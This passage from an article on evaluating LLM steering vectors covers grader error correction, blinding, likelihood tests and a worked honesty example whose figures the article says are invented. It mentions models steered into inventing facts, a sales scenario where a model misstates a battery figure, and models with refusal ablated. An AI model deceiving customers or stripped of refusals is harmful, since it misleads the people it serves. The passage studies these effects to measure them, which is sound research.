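unsteered: (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.17 / 0.85 = 0.20

steered: (0.39 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.70 = 0.20

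and the false gain disappears.

Correcting both conditions with the same pair of error rates can make the estimated gain less accurate. In the mixed sample above, overall sensitivity and specificity are both 0.91, which gives corrected rates of 16 percent without steering and 37 percent with it. The gain is then 21 points, compared with 17 before correction. The formula removes error that is the same in both conditions, but it enlarges any difference that remains, including a false one.

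The correction also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose people label 100 random replies from each condition, and the grader labels so many others that chance hardly affects its observed rates. The standard error of the corrected rate is then about 2.8 points without steering and 5.7 points with it, and the 95 percent interval for the gain runs from about −12 to 12 points. That rules out the false gain of 17 points, but a test this imprecise would usually miss a real gain of 5. Most of the uncertainty comes from specificity on steered text, which is estimated from only about 80 of the labelled replies. If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the correction's denominator is close to zero and the corrected rate is too imprecise to be useful.

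### Prediction-powered inference

A more general method works for ratings as well as yes-or-no labels. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. The grader scores every reply, people label a random subset, and the estimate is

grader's average over all replies + average of (human score − grader's score) over the labelled replies

The estimate takes the grader's rate on the large sample and corrects it for the grader's average error, measured on a smaller sample that people also label. Suppose the grader labels 39 percent of several thousand steered replies careless. People label a random 100 of those replies and find 20 careless, while the grader flags 39 of the same 100. The grader's rate is 19 percentage points higher than the human rate, so the corrected estimate is 39 − 19 = 20 percent. Researchers then repeat the calculation for unsteered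 replies and subtract that estimate from the steered one.

The random error depends on how much the difference between human and grader varies from reply to reply. With 100 labels and a very large graded sample, the standard errors in the example are as follows.

| Method | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.4 points | 4.2 points |
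| The same, with the grader's part weighted | 2.3 points | 3.3 points |

On unsteered text, adding the grader improves precision as much as labelling about 170 more replies by hand. On steered text, the grader makes so many errors that the basic method is slightly less precise than using the human labels alone. A later version of the method multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight estimated from the data, so a poor grader has less influence. Here the best weights are about 0.8 for unsteered text and 0.5 for steered text.

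Both methods avoid bias even with a poor grader, because the human labels correct its average error. A good grader only reduces the number of labels needed. Poor agreement with human raters is therefore less of a problem than it seems if researchers apply a correction. Without one, the grader's errors can still bias the result even when agreement is high.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting the measured rate for the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and giving an interval that reflects uncertainty from both the graded replies and the human labels. An ordinary interval around 39 percent reflects only the uncertainty from the graded replies. With 10,000 of them, it would extend about one point either way and exclude the true rate of 20 percent. A steering study would benefit most from reporting the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately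 for each condition, along with the number of human labels used to estimate them.

### What the corrections need

Both corrections need human labels from every condition being compared. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works when the true rate changes, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many replies are careless. But if steering changes sensitivity or specificity, labels on unsteered replies can't correct the score of steered ones. Each steering strength also needs its own labels, since text at strength 2 may mislead a grader in ways that text at strength 1 does not.

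*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* compares widely differing conditions. It steers one model at many stages of pretraining, from 0.22 percent of the way through to the end, and uses GPT-4.1-mini to grade the results. The paper reports high agreement between the grader and human judgment, and checks its findings with a second grader. But comparing early and late stages also requires the grader to be equally accurate on the clumsy text of a barely trained model and the fluent text of a finished one, and an overall agreement figure cannot establish that.

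The labelled replies must also be a random sample from their condition, or researchers must reweight them. If researchers include extra replies that the grader called careless, without reweighting, they will overestimate both the share of careless replies and the grader's sensitivity.

Finally, the corrections treat the human labels as correct. Suppose the breezy tone also misleads the raters, so that they accept half of the grader's false alarms but label every other reply correctly. They will label 22 percent of the unsteered replies careless (20 plus half of 4) and 30 percent of the steered ones (20 plus half of 20). Both corrections will then give a gain of 8 points, although the true gain is still zero. More labels from the same raters would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

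## Designing an evaluation that can fail

Human labels can correct a grader's errors, but not errors that people share with the grader. Researchers are better protected if they design the test so that an ineffective vector would do badly, and decide beforehand which result would make them drop their claim.

### Hiding which reply was steered

Blinding means keeping the grader from knowing which replies come from the altered model. Some steering studies give the grader this information. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) steered reasoning models towards or away from calling a software tool, then had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify how the reasoning had changed. The graders' instructions identified the baseline reply, the steered reply and the direction of steering. All but one of the categories describe something the steered reply did, such as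 inventing facts to justify its action, and no category would record invented facts that appeared only in the baseline reply.

Esakkiraja and colleagues repeated each comparison with the replies in reverse order but kept the labels attached. The two graders chose the same category in 62% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and task. Both graders had received the same labels, so their agreement isn't evidence that the labels had no influence.

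In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) gave their grader a description of the steering direction and labeled the texts "before steering" and "after steering". The grader rated from 1 to 100 how well the steered text matched the description. The researchers read some of the texts themselves and thought the ratings were too low, so telling a grader what change to expect doesn't always inflate its scores.

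Labels alone can change a grader's ratings. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story elements on a 7-point scale. Ratings were 0.43 points higher when the prompt labeled a set as the grader's own selection than when it labeled the set as another model's. The actual source of the selection had no detectable effect.

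In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) told graders that a text was a revision and gave them a random earlier score below the pass mark. Seven of eight models then rated the same 20 texts lower on average, by up to 0.71 points on a 5-point scale. Warning graders to disregard this information did not reduce the effect in the case the researchers tested. Some labels matter less. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), crediting a statement to a person or a language model changed several graders' agreement ratings by less than 1 percent. None of these experiments used the label "steered", so they don't show how large its effect would be.

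Medical researchers have measured the effect of blinding more directly. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined three studies covering 83 trials, each of which had both blinded and unblinded assessment. Without blinding, the odds ratios for the treatments were 14 percent more favourable.

*SAEScientist-Bench* uses a better design for steering, the shuffled and unlabelled set of steered, unsteered and random-direction answers described earlier. GPT-4o rates each set twice, in a new order each time. If T is the average concept rating, from 0 to 4, the steering score is

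score = 100 × max(0, [T(steered) − max(T(unsteered), T(random))] / 4)

If the averages were, for example, 2.4, 0.1 and 0.3, the score would be 52.5. A vector that does no better than the random one scores zero. The score leaves plenty of room for failure, since *SAEScientist-Bench* reports 57.8 for features chosen by experts and 31.5 for those chosen by the best AI agent.

Shuffling also matters because the order of the answers affects graders' verdicts. If a grader picks a particular answer with probability p regardless of order, its verdict will change between two readings with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50 percent. Awuni and colleagues found that 55.4 percent of verdicts reversed when they swapped the answers, so position must have influenced some of them.

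A simpler way to blind a grader is to show it one response at a time and not mention steering. *Genesis Steering* gives its grader only a request and a response.

### When the text gives the condition away

The instructions in *SAEScientist-Bench* still name the concept and mention steering. If one answer is in Portuguese and two are in English, the grader can infer which one the researchers steered. This does little harm when the target is Portuguese text, because the language is the property the grader is meant to judge. It would do more harm if the target were honesty and the steered answer stood out for its odd style.

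Steering often changes style. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models on 11 datasets and had a model grader score the replies on 15 features, such as formality and use of evidence. The scores changed significantly in 424 of 495 tests. Ambiguity rose in 94 percent of its tests, and contradiction in 91 percent. Perplexity, a common measure of how predictable a text is, correlated at no more than 0.38 with any feature, so a perplexity check would miss many of these changes. But a significant average change over hundreds of replies doesn't mean that a grader could recognise each steered reply.

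Researchers can test the blinding by asking the grader to guess which of two replies came from the steered model. If it is right about half the time, the blinding probably worked. A higher rate isn't necessarily a fault, because an effective vector should make a noticeable difference. It is more useful to compare steered replies with replies from a model that was prompted to show the target property. If both sets show the property equally and the grader can still tell them apart, some other feature of the text reveals which replies were steered.

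Adarsh and colleagues tried to undo the stylistic changes by adding a second vector for the affected feature. They report that this restored the original score in 78 percent of cases. However, the grader that labelled the texts used to build the second vectors also scored the results. They also chose replies whose scores had moved from one end of the scale to the other, and counted a case as a success if any of several strengths worked. Both choices probably make the figure too high.

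Blinding should hide which condition produced a text, but not the evidence the grader needs to judge it. A grader of honesty, for example, needs the relevant facts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares graders that receive the source material behind a text with graders that don't. It measures balanced accuracy, which is the average of a grader's accuracy on acceptable texts and its accuracy on defective ones, so guessing scores 0.5. On one benchmark, the best grader without the source scored 0.587, and the worst grader with it scored 0.775.

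A grader should not receive the expected result. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), graders scored models' descriptions of animated shapes, and an audit found that the grading prompt included the average human score for each clip. The researchers planned to compare the models with those same averages, and they acknowledge that this made the comparison partly circular.

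### Likelihoods of fixed continuations

Blinding matters most when the outcome requires judgment. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found that unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects on subjective outcomes, but that the difference between blinded and unblinded assessment was negligible when subjective and objective outcomes were pooled. Unblinded assessment is unlikely to bias outcomes such as death from any cause, according to *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible*. Researchers who study steering can also choose outcomes that need no grader.

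One option is to measure how probable the model finds texts written in advance. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, proposed this method to meet four criteria:

- The test uses open-ended text, as in ordinary use.
- It takes account of the model's confidence in its words.
- Its results are comparable across behaviours.
- It compares the steered model with a baseline.

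A vector for myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, illustrates the second criterion. The model had to choose between a car now and a better one in a year. The steered model wrote that it preferred the "latter", but at that point it gave "latter" and "immediate" the same probability, 0.39. Without steering, no word for the immediate option was among the ten most likely, so steering had an effect that the written answer didn't show. Grading many sampled replies would also reveal the change, but would take more computation.

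For their main test, Pres and colleagues took 50 open-ended prompts and had GPT-4 write two continuations for each, one showing the target behaviour and one not. They calculated the log-likelihood of each continuation with and without steering, then rescaled the results. An effective steering vector should make continuations with the behaviour more likely and those without it less likely. The table shows the average changes for the quarter of each kind on which the unsteered 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did worst. CAA stands for contrastive activation addition, Panickssery and colleagues' method.

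| Method and target | Rise for texts with the behaviour | Fall for texts without it |
|---|---|---|
| ITI, truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA, avoiding hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA, hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| CAA, corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, myopia | −0.02 | 0.05 |

Pres and colleagues concluded that CAA worked less well than earlier reports had suggested. The vectors for corrigibility and myopia made texts with the target behaviour slightly less likely, but they reduced the likelihood of the other texts more, so the behaviour still became more likely in relative terms. A score based only on the difference between the two kinds of text would have hidden the drop in the target behaviour. The test covers one small model and few prompts, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures.

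Comparing the likelihoods a model assigns to prewritten continuations removes the grader, but someone still has to write the continuations. Pres and colleagues note that GPT-4's wording may be unusual for Llama. Circularity can also return, because a steering vector that adds hedges will make any hedged continuation more likely. Pairs that differ in a single fact, such as "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney", avoid this problem but test only a small part of honesty.

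### Exact answers and actions

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem. Troitskii and colleagues used this check while steering a model with four features linked to habits of reasoning, such as returning to an earlier approach. The model solved 81 of 100 problems without steering, between 79 and 84 with three of the features, and only 61 with the fourth. The grader rated the fourth feature 36 out of 100 for matching its intended direction, and it gave a similar rating, 31, to a feature that had barely affected accuracy. The damage therefore couldn't be detected from the ratings. But accuracy alone can't show whether the model returned to an earlier approach, so the rating is still needed.

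An evaluation can also measure a model's actions, as Hua and colleagues did with type hints. Esakkiraja and colleagues counted how often steering changed whether a model called a tool. In the models' reasoning mode, steering at the highest strengths changed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions, while vectors from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. This is stronger evidence than the graders' labels, because both the tool-call counts and the comparison with unrelated vectors could have contradicted the researchers' claim.

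Tool calls are easy to count, but the count reveals little about the quality of the model's decisions. In one example, a user asked for a song when the only available tool controlled the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music, while the steered model set the volume to 100. An evaluation that only counts tool calls would score the steered response as a success, even though the model used the tool badly.

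### Testing the pipeline on models that are known to differ

A positive control, such as the prompts in Xu and Sun's study, can show that an evaluation is sensitive enough to detect a change. Researchers can also check its sensitivity by running the whole pipeline on models they know differ.

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested safety scoring this way in Norwegian, where they had no labelled benchmark. One language model questioned the tested model and another graded the conversation. They compared ordinary models with copies whose refusal direction had been ablated. With sufficiently capable questioners and graders, the AUC for separating the two groups was between 0.89 and 1.00.

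They also checked what else influenced the scores. The tested model had the largest effect (partial η² of 0.52, where 1 would mean that it explained all the variation not explained by the other factors), followed by the questioner (0.28) and the grader (0.25). The smallest grader gave a label of minor or acceptable to 44 percent of the failures that a much stronger grader labelled severe.

Their figure for repeatability is less convincing. A single run's score was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average, while the average of nine runs was only 0.9 points from it. But the ten-run average includes those nine runs. Leaving out one run always moves the average by one ninth of the distance between that run's score and the ten-run average, so the 0.9 is just 8.3 / 9. If the runs are independent, the ten-run average is itself typically about 2.8 points from the true value, which is small enough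 to detect large differences between models but not small ones.

Gautam and colleagues stress that passing these checks doesn't prove that the score measures safety in real use. Ablation removes refusals along with their stock phrases, so a string match for "I'm sorry" might pass the same test. A stricter check adds a second pair of models that differ in a marker, such as these stock phrases, but not in the property being measured. A good pipeline should separate the original model from the ablated one and give the second pair nearly equal scores.

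### Adding the marker without the property

A marker-only comparison applies the same idea to individual texts. A blinded grader scores the same reply with and without the marker to estimate b, as with the terse and elaborate answers earlier. Researchers can also remove the marker from steered replies and see how much of the gain disappears, as long as removing it doesn't change the property.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) does this for graders of safety. It adds a fixed apology, a citation or an offer to help with something else, all of which are common in safe replies. It also tests longer versions with the same meaning. According to its subtitle, the graders were not robust to such additions. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) pads one of two candidate answers with redundant but fluent text. With ordinary prompting, 4 to 11 percent of outcomes shifted towards the side favoured by the padding,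 depending on the grader. With the most robust prompting method, at most 2 percent did.

This comparison only covers markers that researchers think of. Adarsh and colleagues' procedure can help find others. They had a model grader list the differences between the steered and unsteered replies in 288 pairs, which produced 1,028 suggestions. A person merged these into 26 features, and the researchers kept the 15 on which the grader agreed well enough with a human rater.

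### A worked example: an honesty vector

Suppose researchers have built an honesty vector for a chat model. "The vector makes the model more honest" is too vague to be proven wrong, so they choose a narrower claim. They claim that when the truth would lose the model a sale, the share of replies in which it misstates a fact it has been given falls by at least 10 percentage points if the vector is applied at a fixed layer and strength.

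In the test, the model plays a shop assistant with a fact sheet and an instruction to sell. A customer asks how long a laptop's battery lasts, which is six hours according to the sheet but ten according to the advertisement. Every reply must end with a figure that a program can read. The researchers keep only questions that the unsteered model answers correctly when it has nothing to sell, so a wrong figure is unlikely to come from misreading the sheet.

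The unsteered model must also misstate facts often enough to leave room for improvement. In Heidari and colleagues' study, the scores were already near zero, so steering could hardly lower them. The researchers therefore use a sales instruction under which the model gives a wrong figure about half the time.

They build the vector from 200 contrastive pairs on everyday topics and choose the layer and strength on 100 separate sales scenarios. The final test uses 800 new scenarios about other products. The truth would hurt the sale in 400 of them and help it in the other 400. The second group would show whether the vector simply makes the model criticize its products.

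| Comparison | What it checks |
|---|---|
| 20 random vectors with matched side effects | Whether any disturbance has the same effect |
| A bluntness vector built in the same way | Whether the effect belongs to honesty or to a competing target |
| A hedging vector built in the same way | Whether the grader rewards hedges |
| A prompt that asks for the truth | Whether the test can detect honest behaviour |

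The program provides the main outcome. A model grader from another company also rates the honesty of the whole reply from 0 to 100, because a reply can mislead a customer even if its final figure is right. The grader's input is the fact sheet, the question and one reply, with no information about steering. Someone who hasn't seen the description behind the contrastive pairs writes the grader's rubric. People label 100 random replies from each condition so the researchers can correct the grader's ratings. The researchers also add hedges to 200 unsteered replies for a marker-only comparison.

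They write down the rules before the final test:

- If the prompt that asks for the truth doesn't reduce wrong figures by at least 20 points, the test is too insensitive to use.
- If the 95 percent interval for the vector's reduction lies entirely below 10 points, the claim is refuted.
- If the interval lies entirely above 10 points, the claim holds, provided that the random vectors do clearly worse and wrong figures rise by no more than 5 points when the truth helps the sale.
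- Any other result leaves the claim undecided.

If the bluntness vector did as well as the honesty vector, the researchers could still claim fewer misstatements, but they would have no good reason to credit honesty in particular.

All the results in this table are invented.

| Condition | Grader's honesty score | Hedges per reply | Wrong figure, truth hurts sale | Wrong figure, truth helps sale |
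|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48 | 0.4 | 50% | 4% |
| Honesty vector | 66 | 2.1 | 48% | 5% |
| Hedging vector | 65 | 2.2 | 50% | 4% |
| Bluntness vector | 50 | 0.3 | 47% | 5% |
| Random vectors, average | 47 | 0.4 | 50% | 5% |
| Prompt for the truth | 88 | 0.6 | 8% | 3% |

The honesty vector raises the grader's score by 18 points and the random vectors don't, but wrong figures fall by only two points. A study that relied on the grader alone would have reported a success. Among the 400 scenarios in which the truth hurts the sale, the vector corrects 40 wrong figures and introduces 32 new ones. The 95 percent interval for the reduction runs from about −2 to 6 points, which refutes the claim. The prompt reduces wrong figures by 42 points, so the test is sensitive enough to detect a real improvement.

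Added hedges account for most of the higher score, based on the marker-only comparison. Suppose that adding two hedges to an unsteered reply raises its score by 18 points on average, so b is 9 points per hedge. The honesty vector added 1.7 hedges per reply, which accounts for 15.3 of the 18 points. A typical steered reply might tell the customer that the battery "should probably last around ten hours, though I could be mistaken".

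With only 50 scenarios in which telling the truth hurts the sale, similar percentages would have given an interval from about −10 to 14 points. The researchers would have had to call the claim undecided, even if the grader's score had looked just as impressive.
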